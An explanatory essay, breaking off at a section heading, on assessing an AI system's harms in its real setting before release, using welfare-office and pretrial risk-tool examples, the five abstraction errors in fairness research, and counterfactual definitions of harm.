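# Assessing the harms of an AI system in its setting before release

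## What is being assessed, and when

Sociotechnical harm assessment means judging, before an AI system is released, how it may hurt people in the particular setting where it will be used. Most AI evaluation consists of scoring a trained model's answers to prepared questions. A sociotechnical assessor instead considers how the system would be used in a court, hospital ward or welfare office, and who would be worse off as a result.

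The developer of a program that screens benefit applications may claim that it is equally accurate for two groups of applicants. The welfare office needs a different assurance, that neither group will be wrongly refused more often once staff use the program. The developer's claim does not guarantee this. Suppose 1,000 eligible people from each group apply, and the program wrongly flags 100 in each. Caseworkers telephone everyone flagged to correct mistakes. In one group, the calls clear 80 of the 100. In the other, where many people work shifts or speak the office's language poorly, the calls clear 40. The office has then wrongly refused 20 people from the first group and 60 from the second, even though the program made the same number of errors in each.

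Engineers call the two questions verification and validation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines verification as giving grounds for believing that a system meets its specification, and validation as ensuring that the specification and the finished system meet the needs of the user, the developer or society. If the specification requires equal error rates, a test of the program can verify whether it has them. Deciding whether equal error rates were the right requirement is part of validation, and nobody can do that without knowing about the telephone calls.

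### The terms

A *model* is the trained program that turns inputs into outputs. An *AI system* is a model together with the software, interface and instructions through which people use it. The boundary between them is not fully settled. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, searched academic papers, laws and standards and found 83 definitions of the system or related terms and 43 of the model. Their own definitions assign the architecture and trained parameters (the numbers a program learns from data) to the model, and additional components, such as the interface, to the system.

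Courts and regulators have already had to deal with the difference between a model and the system built around it. In the AlienChat case, which Sun and colleagues describe, a Chinese court convicted the developers of a chat application for producing obscene material. It placed the fault with them rather than the underlying model because it found that components of their system had elicited the behaviour. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data used to train the model, then let the service return once OpenAI had added disclosures. Those disclosures did not change the model, which may still have contained the data. It matters to an assessor who can change each part, because a welfare office that buys a system may be able to rewrite its instructions but can seldom retrain the model.

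The *setting* is the place where an AI system is used, including its people, tasks, rules, incentives and institutions. *CIRCLE* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI in real-world use, defines a model's capabilities as what it can reliably do "given specified inputs and conditions". A setting also has conditions that nobody specified, such as missed telephone calls. A *sociotechnical system* is the people, organisations and technology that work together, treated as one system.

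*Affected people* are all those whose interests the system affects, including those who never use it. In the welfare office, the caseworkers are the operators and the applicants are the people decided about. Bystanders include an applicant's children, the landlord waiting for the rent, and other applicants whose files sit untouched while staff phone the people on the list. These roles can overlap, since a caseworker whose manager counts how often she overrules the program also has interests at stake. Some affected people are much less visible than others. Operators can complain to the supplier, but an applicant may never learn that a program contributed to the refusal, and the landlord will not appear in any log.

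*Harm* is a setback to someone's interests compared with a stated *baseline*, such as the office's current practice. A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions. If caseworkers have too little time to question a flag, that is a hazard even in a week when every flag happens to be right.

Published definitions of hazard vary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a hazard as "any event or activity" with the potential to cause harm. The OECD's proposal *Name it to tame it* includes events and circumstances that could plausibly lead to harm, and reserves "incident" for actual harm. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) defines hazards as conditions that can result in a system producing harm, which is closest to the usage here. Defining hazards as events suits a register of things that have gone wrong,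 but an assessor working before release can find hazardous conditions, such as an overworked office, on a first visit.

*Risk* combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Before release, the probability is usually harder to estimate. An office can work out how wrongly refusing a month's benefit would affect a household long before it can say how many such refusals there will be. De Jong (2025), in *Ethics Readiness of Technology*, reports the objection that talk of "risk" misleads when the probabilities are completely unknown, though she adds that a possible harm may be large enough to deserve attention even if it is unlikely.

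Removing hazards one at a time may not reduce harm. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute gives the example of Hurricane Katrina, after which attention to the broken levee led to a $14.5 billion flood control system. But weakened public services and other failing infrastructure had also contributed to nearly 1,400 deaths, and a better levee fixes neither. The essay recommends starting from the harm and working back to its causes, whether in the model or outside it. Defenders of model-level controls reply that a fix in the model applies to every later use at once, and that some outputs are harmful in any setting. This argument is strong for images of child sexual abuse but much weaker for benefit decisions, where a flag on a file harms no one until someone acts on it.

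### From coal mines to chatbots

The practice of treating people and machinery as one system comes from British coal mining. In 1949, output in the newly nationalised pits was not keeping up with mechanisation, and men were leaving for the factories. Ken Bamforth, a former miner training as a researcher at the Tavistock Institute in London, revisited his old colliery in South Yorkshire that year. His colleague Eric Trist recounts what he saw there in *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (1981). Mechanised "longwall" mining had split the work into single tasks, one man to each, with supervisors to coordinate them. On a new seam called Haighmoor, small groups were swapping tasks and managing themselves, much as miners had before mechanisation, and there were few accidents and absences. The regional coal board disliked the implications and stopped the research. It also objected to any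 mention of Haighmoor in Trist and Bamforth's paper on conventional longwall working, *Some social and psychological consequences of the Longwall Method of coal-getting* (1951).

Better evidence came from Durham, where researchers compared self-managing groups of 40 to 50 men on a conventional longwall face with a face that had the same conditions, equipment and kind of workforce but the usual division of labour. Output was 25 percent higher under the self-managing groups, and accidents, sickness and absenteeism were half as common. The result calls for some caution, because Trist was the idea's chief advocate and the groups had also devised their own pay scheme, so the comparison can't separate the effect of pay from that of organisation. Even so, nobody could have predicted a difference of that size by inspecting the machinery, because it was the same on both faces.

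Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum applied a related idea to computing in 1996, when they sorted bias in computer systems by its source. Preexisting bias comes from social institutions and practices. For example, a screening program might learn from old fraud cases collected when investigators visited one district far more than the others. Technical bias comes from technical constraints, as when a database cuts off long surnames and then fails to match their owners' records. Emergent bias arises in use, as when an office adopts a program built for single adults and runs it on families. A careful developer has some chance of finding the problems with the fraud cases and the surnames in the laboratory, but emergent bias is harder to find there because the program has not yet been run on families.

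The same decade produced value sensitive design, a method for building chosen values into a technology. *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach* describes how the method alternates between conceptual, empirical and technical investigations. Later machine-learning research on fairness was narrower and looked mainly for mathematical conditions on a model's outputs. Around 2019, critics objected that this work left out the surroundings that determine whether an output hurts anyone. They named five errors of abstraction, which are ways of leaving too much out of the description.

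General-purpose models made the difficulty worse. Developers release them without fixing their uses in advance, so the setting may not exist when the developer runs the tests. *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (Solaiman, Talat and colleagues, 2023), which began with workshops of thirty experts, divides impacts into two groups. Seven kinds, including stereotyping, privacy and environmental cost, can be evaluated in a "base system" that has no predetermined application. Five more, including effects on labour, inequality and the concentration of authority, need a societal context. Around the same time, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a three-layer framework that adds human interaction and systemic impact to tests of capability.

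Researchers disagree about how much the context-free half is worth. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that it gives only narrow insights but keep it because it can expose patterns that are unacceptable in any context. In the doctoral thesis *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) argues that static benchmarks cannot adequately evaluate generative AI. Both can be right, since a test may be inadequate on its own and still worth running. For example, testers don't need to study a model in a hospital to find that it recites people's medical records.

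### When an assessment can still change something

An assessment is useful only while someone can act on it. The welfare office first decides whether to build a system, buy one or do without. It has nothing to test yet, but it can still drop the project easily, and if it buys, it can write terms into the contract, such as access to the system's records, notice before the supplier swaps the model, and the right to end the contract. During design, someone has to decide what the caseworker sees on the screen, how suspicious a file must look before the program flags it, and whether she can overrule the flag without explaining herself to a manager.

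The next stage is a *pilot*, which is limited use in the real setting before a decision on full release. The office can now count real refusals for the first time, and the design can still be changed. After full release, the remaining choices are monitoring, repair and withdrawal.

A good pilot does not guarantee a good release, because the pilot can change the setting that the release will enter. Trist describes an American mine that tried self-managing groups in one section during the 1970s, with gains in productivity and safety. Men outside the scheme already resented its privileges when the mine started a second section, where some inexperienced recruits won places at the top rate of pay. The quarrel split the men's union, and the attempt to extend the scheme to the whole mine failed.

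All these decisions involve a problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described in 1980. While a technology is young, people can still control it, but they know too little about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that the effects become evident only as people turn the technology into products, deploy it, scale it up and embed it in social and economic life. Those same steps make it hard to remove. After two years with the screening program, for example, the office may have dropped its old forms and cut the jobs of the people who used to read the files. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) finds the same pattern in generative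 AI, where many risks became apparent only after wide deployment.

Collingridge proposed remedies for his dilemma, but Genus and Stirling complain that writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the remedies. He advised keeping several options open and moving in small steps. He preferred technologies whose mistakes can be detected quickly and whose "control cost", the cost of correcting a mistaken decision, is low. Where nobody can know that cost in advance, he favoured low fixed costs. For the welfare office, this might mean signing a one-year contract, starting with a single branch, and keeping a manual route open.

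De Jong doubts that flexibility is enough. Designers need foresight to know which parts to keep adjustable, so the knowledge problem returns, and in practice flexibility often amounts to little more than a periodic review. Some harms also outlast the correction. A family that lost its home in winter does not get it back when the threshold is lowered the next spring. Genus and Stirling add that Collingridge never explains how to determine in advance who counts as affected, which is a serious gap for bystanders because they are the easiest to overlook.

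She proposes fitting the method to the maturity of the technology. Early on, ethicists should examine the visions and promises that people attach to it, then turn to its consequences as these become clearer. She developed this approach for quantum technology, and it applies only partly to AI, because an office may install a mature product in a setting where nobody has tried it.

The dilemma is probably milder for a single office, though, than for a whole technology. Collingridge thought that knowledge of a class of similar decisions could help people avoid big mistakes, and other offices may already have made such decisions. Some evidence is available before the system itself is available. The kinds of evidence below are listed roughly from earliest to latest, and the later kinds are mostly closer to real use.

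| Kind of evidence | When an office can first have it | How close it comes to real use |
|---|---|---|
| Description and analysis of the setting on paper | Before deciding to build or buy | Real setting, no system in it yet |
| Forecasts of harm | Before deciding to build or buy | Imagined use |
| Accounts from affected people | Before deciding to build or buy, and again at each later point | First-hand knowledge of the setting, often only a description of the system |
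| Model tests that include the user's circumstances | Once there is a candidate model | Real outputs, invented or scripted users |
| Experiments with people using the system | Once there is a working prototype | Real people, staged tasks |
| Pilot | After design, before full release | Real use, limited in scale and time |
| Records of systems in use | After release; for similar systems elsewhere, from the start | Real use at full scale, though borrowed records describe another setting |

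## Why a fair model does not make a fair outcome

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) sets out the five errors of abstraction mentioned above. Abstraction means describing a component only by its inputs and outputs, and programmers learn it in their first course. Machine learning researchers applied the habit to fairness when they built models to meet a *fairness criterion*, a mathematical condition on how outcomes or errors are distributed across groups.

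Selbst and colleagues argue that courts and hiring processes can be fair or unfair because they decide what happens to people. A model is only one part of such a process, so they call it "a category error" to describe the model as fair by itself.

The main example is the pretrial hearing in American courts. After an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the defendant until trial, set bail, or keep them in jail. In many courts the judge also sees a score from a risk assessment tool, which usually predicts whether the defendant will miss a court date and sometimes whether they will commit another crime.

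An analyst can view a tool that scores defendants through three frames. In the *algorithmic frame*, she asks only how well the model predicts the recorded outcomes, including for people it has not seen before. She cannot define fairness in this frame, because she takes the records as given and has no reason to look at anyone's race. In the *data frame*, she questions the inputs and outputs. She might ask whether the arrest records are skewed, or whether the tool wrongly flags Black defendants more often. Most research on fair machine learning works in this frame. The *sociotechnical frame* adds the people and institutions that act on the score, and it is the only one in which she can ask who goes to jail.

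### When the judge overrules the tool

The *framing error* is leaving out part of the system that determines whether the result is fair. Suppose a tool assesses 1,000 defendants from each of two groups and recommends detaining 200 in each. Judges release everyone the tool does not flag. Of the people it does flag, they release half in the first group and a tenth in the second. The court therefore jails 100 people from the first group and 180 from the second, which makes people in the second group 80 percent more likely to go to jail. As with the welfare office's telephone calls, the disparity arises after the model has produced its output.

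Selbst and colleagues point out that a supplier's guarantee may depend on a condition the court does not meet. A promise to keep racial disparity below some percentage "if you use these thresholds" holds only if judges apply those thresholds. In practice, some judges defer to the scores, some ignore them, and some depart from them more readily for one kind of defendant than another.

Adjusting the model is an awkward fix. For the same judges to jail 135 people from each group, the tool would have to flag 270 people in the first group and 150 in the second. It would then fail any test of equal recommendations, and the adjustment would work only until the judges changed their habits.

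The totals also don't show whether the judges are wrong. The judges may be favouring the first group, or they may know that the tool overstates risk for that group, perhaps because many of its members live far from the courthouse and missed earlier hearings when the bus did not come. An assessor therefore needs the reasons for the overrides as well as the counts. Studies of courts in Kentucky and Virginia found that uneven overrides are a concern, and the section on systems already in use discusses them further.

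Nobody can observe how judges will respond to a tool before its release. In *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2023) therefore looked for tools that cannot widen the gap between groups, whichever recommendations the judges follow. They measure this gap among people who deserve the favourable decision, such as low-risk defendants who should not be detained. Their method requires knowing how judges decide without the tool, which a court can estimate from past cases.

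Suppose that, without a tool, judges release 60 of every 100 such people in one group and 50 in the other. The table shows how many are released in each group under two tools that both treat the groups identically.

| Judges follow the tool for | Tool recommends releasing 70 in each group | Tool recommends releasing 55 in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Neither group | 60 and 50 | 60 and 50 |
| The better-treated group only | 70 and 50 | 55 and 50 |
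| The worse-treated group only | 60 and 70 | 60 and 55 |
| Both groups | 70 and 70 | 55 and 55 |

With the more lenient tool, the gap doubles from 10 to 20 if judges take its advice only for the group they already favour. With the other tool, the gap never exceeds 10. Ge and colleagues prove a general rule that, for every type of defendant, the tool must be at least as lenient as the judges towards the worse-treated group and no more lenient than they are towards the better-treated group. The tool's own gap must also be no larger than the judges'.

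The rule that provides this protection also stops the tool from recommending release for more people in the better-treated group, even when they deserve it. If judges fully followed the stricter tool in the table, they would jail five more of these people per hundred than before. Where judges already treat the groups equally, the only tool that satisfies the rule is one that repeats their decisions.

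Ge and colleagues also show that a tool cannot always be fair on its own, safe against uneven overrides, and more accurate than the judges all at once. When these goals conflict, they suggest that it may be better to drop the requirement that the tool be fair on its own. A model that fails a fairness test may therefore still make a court fairer.

They tested this on sentencing records from Virginia, using 15,106 decisions from before the state introduced its risk tool to estimate each judge's habits. In a simulation covering 170 judges, a conventionally fair tool made outcomes fairer on average but less fair for 14 percent of the judges. With their design, outcomes became less fair for only two judges, and by a negligible amount. The simulation assumes that judges would override a new tool in the same pattern as the real one. The proof does not need that assumption, but it does assume that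 a judge who disregards the tool decides as she would have without it.

### Moving a tool to another setting

Selbst and colleagues trace the framing error partly to how highly programmers value reusable code. Machine learning encourages reuse because its practitioners group problems by mathematical form. The same classification software can predict whether a defendant will reoffend, a borrower will default, or an applicant will be a bad employee. Researchers have made fairness methods reusable too. One well-regarded design wraps around any classifier and makes its outputs meet a chosen fairness criterion.

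The *portability error* is assuming that a tool that suits one setting will suit another. Every such tool depends on assumptions about the world. Some depend on the recorded data being close to the facts that matter, and others on the groups being broadly alike with respect to the task. Either assumption may be reasonable for an employer but wrong for a court, and may not even hold from one county's court to the next. Techniques for adapting a model to a new setting treat the move as a change in the statistics of the data, so they can adjust for a second court that sees more drug cases, but not for the fact that its judges have to stand for election.

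The anthropologist Madeleine Akrich saw something similar in her study of light bulbs and generators that French engineers had developed for West Africa. The engineers had allowed for different electrical connections but had not considered how villagers might share a generator, or how people there metered and paid for electricity, and the equipment failed.

Better documentation of bias-reduction methods helps, and *BiMi Sheets* (2025) offers a standard form for recording what each method assumes and where it applies. It also cautions that documentation cannot replace an analysis of the decision process. The welfare office from the previous section should remember this when reading a supplier's references, because good results in another city reflect that city's caseworkers as well as the program.

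### What a formula leaves out

The *formalism error* is to treat a mathematical definition as the whole meaning of fairness. One difficulty is that the definitions conflict (see the next section). Mathematics cannot determine which to use, because the choice depends on who suffers from each kind of mistake. When an automated résumé screen wrongly rejects someone, that person loses the chance at the job, whereas when it wrongly passes someone, the employer conducts an unnecessary interview. In a criminal court, a false alarm may keep a person locked up.

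Selbst and colleagues raise a deeper objection, which would hold even if everyone agreed on one formula for fairness. Fairness depends partly on procedure. A formula based only on outcomes can't distinguish illegally dismissing a worker because of her race from dismissing her for a lawful reason, because she loses her job either way.

A formal measure of discrimination can leave out parts of the law it is based on. Under a federal guideline in American employment law, it is a warning sign if one group's selection rate is less than 80 percent of another's. Computer scientists turned this ratio into a formal measure of discrimination, but in law it is only the first step of an argument. The employer may answer that the test is related to the job and necessary to the business, and the worker may reply that the employer refused an equally effective alternative that discriminated less. *Roles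 for Computing in Social Change* (Abebe, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) adds that some practitioners now enforce the ratio strictly while overlooking other aspects of discrimination.

The definition of discrimination also varies between societies and over time. Legislatures, courts and campaigners revise it, but a definition written in code stays the same until someone rewrites it. Selbst and colleagues consider it undemocratic to set such a definition without a transparent process, because doing so takes a side in an ongoing dispute.

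Engineers still rely heavily on formulas. In *Fairness Across Fields*, Valença and de Souza Santos (2026) examined 45 literature reviews from software engineering, all of which defined fairness by the distribution of results. Nineteen treated it as a formal property of the system. The same number considered how decisions are made, so engineers have not ignored procedure altogether.

### What changes once the tool arrives

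Without a risk tool, a probation officer describes the defendant and makes a recommendation, and the judge forms her own view. With a tool, she sees a risk score before she decides. She may defer to it because it looks rigorous, or she may resent a private company's intrusion into her work. Her initial reaction may not last once scores become routine. The *ripple effect error* is to overlook how a technology changes the behaviour and values of the setting it enters.

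In sentencing, for example, risk scores predict dangerousness, which matters most to a court that wants to keep dangerous people locked up. But punishment has other purposes, including rehabilitation, deterrence and retribution, which the scores don't measure. A judge who sees one precise number may give those purposes less weight without deciding to.

People can also draw a new machine into an existing conflict. The sociologist Steve Barley studied the arrival of CT scanners in two otherwise identical hospitals, where radiologists and technicians were already struggling over power. Once the scanners arrived, the two groups also fought over who would manage them and who would interpret the results.

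People who know that a system is assessing them may also adjust to it. COMPAS, a commercial risk score, drew partly on a questionnaire that included a question about how many of a defendant's friends had been arrested. Selbst and colleagues suggest that defendants would have reason to lie, which would make a model that assumes honest answers less accurate. This is conjecture, but it is plausible, and people are known to game credit scores. They also imagine a county that adopts a tool to release more people, then elects a government that uses the same scores to keep people in jail. The model would be identical under both governments, so retesting it would not detect the change in how its scores are used.

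### Whether to build at all

The *solutionism error* is to overlook the possibility that the best answer involves no technology. A designer who starts from a model can widen the analysis to include the judge, then the court, then the police, and may improve the tool at every step without anyone asking whether the court needs it. Selbst and colleagues argue that even careful work of this kind can fail when people still disagree about what fairness requires, or when the setting is so complex that rough approximations are as likely to make things worse as better.

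They therefore recommend taking the five errors in reverse order, starting with solutionism. For pretrial risk assessment, the questions run as follows.

1. *Is a technical tool appropriate here?* If the goal is to jail fewer people before trial, the court should compare the tool with its present procedure and with policies that need no prediction, such as releasing people by default when the charge is non-violent. Sometimes the law has already settled the matter, as in Pennsylvania, which requires a risk tool for sentencing.
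2. *Will the tool affect the setting predictably, and leave the problem it solves unchanged?* A pilot can show whether judges follow the recommendations. If the focus on dangerousness draws the court away from its other goals, the designers should go back to the first question.
3. *Can the tool accommodate what fairness means here, including procedure and disagreement?* The designers could choose a model that lawyers can interpret. The court could give the defence a formal opportunity to contest a score because the data are wrong or the client's circumstances are unusual.
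4. *Do the tool's assumptions match this court?* Software from another field, such as hiring, may need changes or may not suit the court at all, even if it comes with the label "fair".
5. *Does the analysis include the people and data that bear on fairness here?* The designers should state which decision their fairness criterion covers, and it should be the decision to detain or release rather than the score. They should also check that the outcome they want to predict is the one in the data.

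This order suits the timing problem described earlier, but it can't be followed strictly, because answering the second question requires a pilot with a working tool.

A supplier has less reason to ask the first question than any of the others, so the court has to ask it. Abebe and colleagues give a good reason to do so. Many people miss hearings because they have no transport or have mistaken the time, and a court could send reminders or pay bus fares without using a risk score.

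### Where to draw the boundary

Any analysis must leave something out. If the assessor includes the judge, a critic can ask about the police officers whose arrests fill the database, and then about the poverty that makes some people miss their hearings. Selbst and colleagues accept that including everything would defeat the purpose of abstraction. They ask that the analysis include at least one technical element and at least one social element, such as an organisation, a regulation or a human decision. Anyone who claims that the system is fair should also state which parts the claim covers.

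An assessor could meet that modest requirement with the wrong social element, for example by studying how court clerks enter data and leaving out the judges. A later method for finding "misabstractions", described two sections below, is meant to make the choice more systematic. An assessor can also change one element within a plausible range and see whether different people are harmed. In the example above, the judges belong inside the boundary because the number jailed would fall from 180 to 100 if they released half of the flagged people in the second group, as they do in the first.

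Some critics want a much wider assessment. In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green (2021) uses the example of pretrial tools to argue that focusing on single decision points can make a reform look fair while it reproduces injustice. An assessor who studied the judge as well as the tool, but looked only at the hearing, would still be open to this criticism because the hearing is a single decision point that comes after the arrest.

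An assessment that extends beyond the model to its social setting still needs technical analysis. In *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness*, Dolata, Feuerriegel and Schwabe (2021) reviewed 310 articles and warn against purely social analysis as well as purely technical analysis. They give the example of a ban on collecting data about gender or ethnicity, which disables methods that use those data to detect and reduce discrimination, even though the ban may look like a protection against it.

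### The case for formal methods

One benefit of the tool in the worked example was that it recorded a recommendation for every defendant, so an assessor could see that judges treated the same advice differently in the two groups. Without the tool, the court would have had only the judges' decisions and whatever reasons they chose to give.

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) argue more broadly in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that algorithms can expose discrimination that human discretion hides. People conceal their motives and often do not know them. One eye-tracking study found that hiring managers spend an average of six seconds on a résumé. Anyone with access to a model can rerun it with the applicant's sex changed and see whether the result differs, which is impossible with a manager.

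Kleinberg and colleagues separate the program that scores applicants from the training program that produces it. People choose which outcome to predict, which information to supply, and which procedure and past cases to use in training. Any discrimination that the scoring adds must come from these choices, and an investigator can examine each one. For instance, a police force that trains a model to predict arrests will favour recruits who are likely to make many arrests over those who are good at gaining a neighbourhood's trust. That preference might go unnoticed in an ordinary interview.

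An algorithm can also measure a trade-off. Suppose a university wants a class that is racially diverse and earns high grades. It can rank applicants by their predicted first-year grades, then calculate how far the average predicted grade would fall, if at all, at each level of diversity. The university still has to decide which level to choose, but having the figures makes that decision hard to avoid.

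Kleinberg and colleagues cite a study of New York's pretrial decisions in which better ranking of defendants by risk would, in principle, allow the city to jail 42 percent fewer people with no increase in crime. Black and Hispanic people, who make up nine in ten of those in jail, would benefit most. But the city would get the full benefit only if judges followed the ranking, and Selbst and colleagues criticize the assumption that they would.

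*Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019) argues that an algorithm that violates some measure of fairness need not lead to worse outcomes than unaided human decisions. A critic who rejects a tool for its disparities should therefore say how large the disparities were without it.

Stating a goal mathematically can also reveal a disagreement about it. Abebe and colleagues describe two reasonable aims for a programme that gives subsidies to households facing sudden losses of income. It could minimise the number of households that fall into hardship, or it could protect the worst-off household. In some cases, the two aims rank households in exactly opposite orders, so officials who had agreed to "help those in need" could find that they disagree about which households to help first.

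Pretrial "risk" is another example. The legally relevant danger is that the defendant will flee or violently hurt someone, but many tools predict whether the defendant will miss any appointment. Because the designers had to specify the outcome to predict, campaigners could object to the mismatch.

Technical experts can help prevent a system from being built. When the American immigration authorities wanted an algorithm to judge whether visa applicants would become "positively contributing" members of society, a group of computing scholars explained that no computational method could do so reliably. The authorities later abandoned the plan. But Abebe and colleagues warn that criticizing a tool's accuracy may only prompt someone to build a more accurate one. That would not satisfy people who object to police use of facial recognition even when it works perfectly.

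Kleinberg and colleagues are optimistic only if developers store the training data and give investigators access to it. Without such safeguards, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. They also acknowledge that prediction is different from explanation. If a firm is hostile to women, its records may show that women there are less productive. A model trained on those records will predict that the next woman will be less productive too, but the firm cannot use it to learn what would happen if the hostility stopped.

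*Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (Cooper and Abrams, 2021) disputes that fairness and accuracy inherently trade off. "Accuracy" usually means agreement with recorded labels. If lenders wrongly marked qualified Black applicants as likely to default, a model that corrects the mistake will look less accurate. Its designers may then report that fairness reduced accuracy, when the model only disagrees with incorrect labels.

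This objection is strong where the label is someone's judgement, and Kleinberg and colleagues themselves warn against training on such labels. It is weaker where the outcome is a fact, such as whether a defendant came to court. Even then, an exact trade-off covers only the options included in the calculation. A court can plot missed hearings against detentions without learning whether paying defendants' bus fares would have helped more of them attend.

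### The same errors in AI safety and robotics

Researchers outside fairness make these errors too. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) compares fair machine learning with AI safety, which it associates mainly with the fear that highly capable AI could escape human control, and with research on robots and other automated systems that work around people. The three fields grew out of worries about inequality, extinction and accidents, respectively. Each tried to bring more of the human world into its analysis, but the paper argues that all three still framed their problems too narrowly.

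AI safety researchers recognised that the objective written into a program may differ from what people want. But some of their formal work reduces the problem to a game between an AI agent and a human collaborator, and often uses the economist's assumption that agents are perfectly rational. A hospital has many people with conflicting aims, so a proof about one rational person applies to little of what happens there.

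Research on self-driving cars has a similar gap. To plan a lane change, engineers predict how nearby drivers will behave and add a safety rule that takes over when someone acts unexpectedly. This accounts for the drivers on that stretch of road, but large numbers of self-driving cars could also change traffic, road design and the demand for travel. According to Andrus and colleagues, technical researchers have mostly treated these effects as more variables to include, without questioning whether such cars should become the main form of transport.

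Andrus and colleagues drew on the history of each field and selected research but did not count how often the errors occur, so their comparison is better evidence that the errors extend beyond fairness than that they are typical of any field. All three fields have also changed since 2021. Still, a buyer who hears that a system is "safe" should ask which people and conditions the claim covers, just as a buyer of a "fair" system should.

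Andrus and colleagues also doubt that knowing the five errors is enough to foresee harm in a particular place. Coursework can make engineers cautious, but it can't acquaint them with a courtroom or a hospital ward. They propose training graduate students in something like a medical or legal clinic, where students would provide a service under supervision and get to know the people who depend on it.

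## Harm compared with what, and by whose standard

Suppose human reviewers in the welfare office wrongly reject 20 eligible applicants a month. The office runs a screening tool on the same claims, and the tool wrongly rejects 15. The reviewers would have approved 10 of those 15. Wrongful rejections therefore fall by 5, but 10 people are worse off than they would have been under human review.

Whether this tool is harmful depends on what the office compares it with. An assessor cannot settle from data alone which comparison to use, which errors matter most, who gets to judge that, or what the office should accept as evidence that it has wrongly refused someone. An assessor who leaves these questions open can collect excellent figures and still be unable to say whether to release the tool.

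### Worse off than what

Philosophers usually start from the *counterfactual comparative account*, on which an event harms a person if she would have been better off without it. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, compares the person's actual situation with her situation in the closest possible world where the event does not happen, which is the imagined world that otherwise differs least from the real one. Critics still find fault with this account, but LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026) describes accounts of this type as dominant.

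In the welfare office, the account implies that the tool harms the 10 people it rejects whom the reviewers would have approved. It also implies that the tool benefits 15 of the 20 people whom the reviewers would have rejected, because it approves them.

Those 5 people are a problem for the account. The tool rejects them, but they are no worse off than they would have been without it, because the reviewers would have rejected them too. Philosophers call this *preemption*. In a typical example, one thief steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before another thief would have, and the account implies that the first thief did Bob no harm.

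The account also makes it hard to distinguish harming someone from failing to benefit them. A waiter who gets no tip is worse off than if the diner had tipped. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, think it could be reasonable to call this harm in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but odd in a country where nobody expects a tip. Klocksiem's *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (2012) discusses further objections, including Derek Parfit's non-identity problem, which rarely arises in a benefits office. A policy that affects who is born can't make those people worse off than they would otherwise have been, because without it they would not exist.

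Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned the account into a formula that an AI system could use. The analyst first chooses a *default action* to serve as the baseline. Harm is then the amount by which the person would have been better off under the default action, with zero wherever the default would have been no better:

harm = expected value of max(0, U(default) − U(actual))

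Utility, U, is a number for how well off the person is. Benefit uses the same formula as harm, with the two utilities swapped. Richens and colleagues prove that the change in expected utility always equals expected benefit minus expected harm. If an approved claim has a utility of 1 and a rejected one has a utility of 0, the tool's benefit is 15, its harm is 10, and the difference is the 5 errors saved.

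An office that looks only at the difference will rate this tool the same as one that rescues 5 people and harms nobody. Richens and colleagues avoid this by counting each unit of harm 1 + λ times. This tool is then worth adopting only if 15 is greater than 10 × (1 + λ), so λ must be below 0.5. If the office thinks a new wrongful rejection is more than one and a half times as bad as an old one, it should keep its reviewers.

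Giving extra weight to harm can change a decision with little loss of benefit. Richens and colleagues applied the method to a statistical model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, and measured harm against taking no drug. A dose slightly below the most effective one reduced the average benefit by 2 percent and the harm by 90 percent.

### Two accounts, one set of facts

Beckers and colleagues replace the default action with a *default utility*, a level of well-being used as the standard in the given case. An action harms someone if it leaves her below that level and some other action would have led to a better outcome. They also use a more elaborate definition of causation, under which the first thief counts as the cause of Bob's loss.

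The law entitles eligible applicants to the benefit, so receiving it is a natural standard. By that standard, the tool harms all 15 people it wrongly rejects, including the 5 whom the reviewers would also have rejected. The reviewers harmed 20, so the tool is an improvement. If the default action is instead the reviewers' decision, the tool harms the 10 people they would have approved.

The same disagreement arises over an example of two drugs. Half of patients with a certain disease die without treatment. A cautious drug cures 60 percent and does nothing for the others, while an aggressive drug cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent. With either drug, 80 percent survive. According to Richens and colleagues, doctors favour the cautious drug because it harms no one, whereas the aggressive drug harms the 10 percent who die of it but would have lived without treatment.

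Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, also conclude that the cautious drug is less harmful, but they calculate that it harms 16 percent of patients and the aggressive drug harms 20 percent. They compare each drug with the other as well as with no treatment. The cautious drug fails to save 20 percent of patients, and the aggressive drug would have cured four fifths of those. The aggressive drug directly kills 20 percent, and they count all of these deaths as harm, even though the disease would have killed some of those patients anyway. A regulator who asked what share of patients the cautious drug harms could therefore get answers of 0 and 16 percent from people who agree on all the facts.

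Each side has a good counterexample to the other's account. Beckers and colleagues imagine a doctor who follows the clinical guidelines and prescribes a drug that causes a rare and terrible allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default action, the doctor can't have harmed the patient. Richens and colleagues answer that the sensible default here is no treatment. They also object that the rival account implies harm where nobody could have changed the result. In their example, an officer does not try to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter kills the soldier. If the officer had tried, a different sharpshooter would have killed the soldier.

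Neither group offers a general rule for choosing the default, and both see the freedom to choose it as an advantage. For an assessor, this agreement matters more than their dispute.

### Choosing a baseline

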